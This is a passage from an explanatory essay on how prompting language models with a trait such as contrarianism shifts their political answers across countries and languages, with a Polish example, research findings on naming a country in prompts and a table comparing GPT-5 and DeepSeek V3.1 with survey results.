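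This method comes closer to setting a fixed reference point, because the examples state what the two sides believe. A developer could write them from the positions of Tusk's supporters and PiS's supporters, and use the same ones in every language. The method could also leave a personality intact. Phan and colleagues point out that a person who hates cats isn't biased against them if they hate all animals equally. By that standard, a chatbot can be rude about Polish politicians without being biased, as long as it is equally rude about Tusk and Kaczyński.

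The researchers tested the method only on subjects from American and Western politics, though they expect it to work for other countries and for systems with several parties. Two examples would not represent Poland well, because Konfederacja opposes both of the larger camps. The researchers acknowledge that the midpoint isn't always the consensus. On some subjects it would be false, as with an answer halfway between a historian of Auschwitz and a Holocaust denier, so somebody has to decide which disputes have two legitimate sides.

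### Naming the reference point

The easiest remedy is to specify in the instruction whose claims the model should question. Instead of "be contrarian", a developer could write: "Question the claims of the government of the country under discussion, and hold its opponents to the same standard of evidence." The instruction would no longer depend on what "mainstream" means in Polish or Hindi, and the model would need no further training.

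Nobody appears to have tested this remedy on a trait. The closest experiments name a country without adding a personality. In all three models that Jeripity Venkata tested (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), naming the user's country in English changed the advice more than switching to the local language did. This comparison is rough because it used a single set of English answers as the baseline for every country. When a cleaner comparison kept the country's name in the prompt and changed only the language, the local language made Claude's advice slightly less individualist and Gemini's slightly more so, but didn't significantly change GPT-5.4's. Naming a reference point may therefore reduce the language's influence without removing it in every model.

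A country's name can also trigger a stereotype. The models' advice was more individualist than people's answers to the World Values Survey for most countries, but less individualist for Japan, apparently because the advice reflected a stereotype of Japanese users as more traditional than they are.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares models' answers with survey results after a system prompt named a country. The table gives the distance from that country's results, and a lower number means a closer match:

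| Country named | GPT-5: no country | GPT-5: country named | DeepSeek V3.1: no country | DeepSeek V3.1: country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 205 | 159 | 153 | 209 |
| India | 187 | 128 | 168 | 81 |
| China | 237 | 181 | 258 | 180 |
| Iran | 202 | 203 | 154 | 126 |
| Japan | 255 | 253 | 252 | 98 |
| United States | 87 | 83 | 52 | 98 |

Naming the country in the prompt helped in most cases, but the exceptions were large. DeepSeek moved away from French opinion when the prompt named France. When the prompt named Iran, GPT-5 came no closer to Iranian opinion, but its answers changed so much that they ended up 84 points from Chinese opinion, closer than when the prompt named China. A developer who saw only that the answers had changed might think the model had adapted to Iran.

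*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports that when a model stands in for respondents to a European survey, a country's name may trigger one general assumption about everyone who lives there. On some questions, the model also ranks the countries backwards. Such assumptions would be a poor basis for contrarianism. A model that assumes all Poles are devout Catholics would attack the Church to defy a supposed consensus, but it would be repeating what many people in Warsaw already think.

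Naming a group or institution might avoid this, because "the government" requires less guesswork than "what Poles believe". But the developer would first have to choose which scale should stay steady across languages. An instruction to question every government should move answers left in some countries and right in others, and training away this difference would defeat the instruction's purpose. A developer who wants the same left–right effect everywhere has to specify a political position instead of a general trait.

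Wording alone may not be enough either. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on political even-handedness, the models' rhetoric became more balanced, but their answers became less helpful by about the same amount. An instruction to question the government could also make answers less helpful if it led the model to add suspicion to every answer about taxes or hospitals.

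A developer could run the three-country test with "be contrarian", the same phrase plus the country's name, and the full instruction to question the government. If the full instruction works, it should have a similar effect on the government scale in every country and prompting language. The model would also need current information, since an election can turn the government it learned about in training into the opposition. In Poland, even current information might not make clear whom to question, because Tusk remained prime minister after Nawrocki, whom the opposition party PiS supported, became president.
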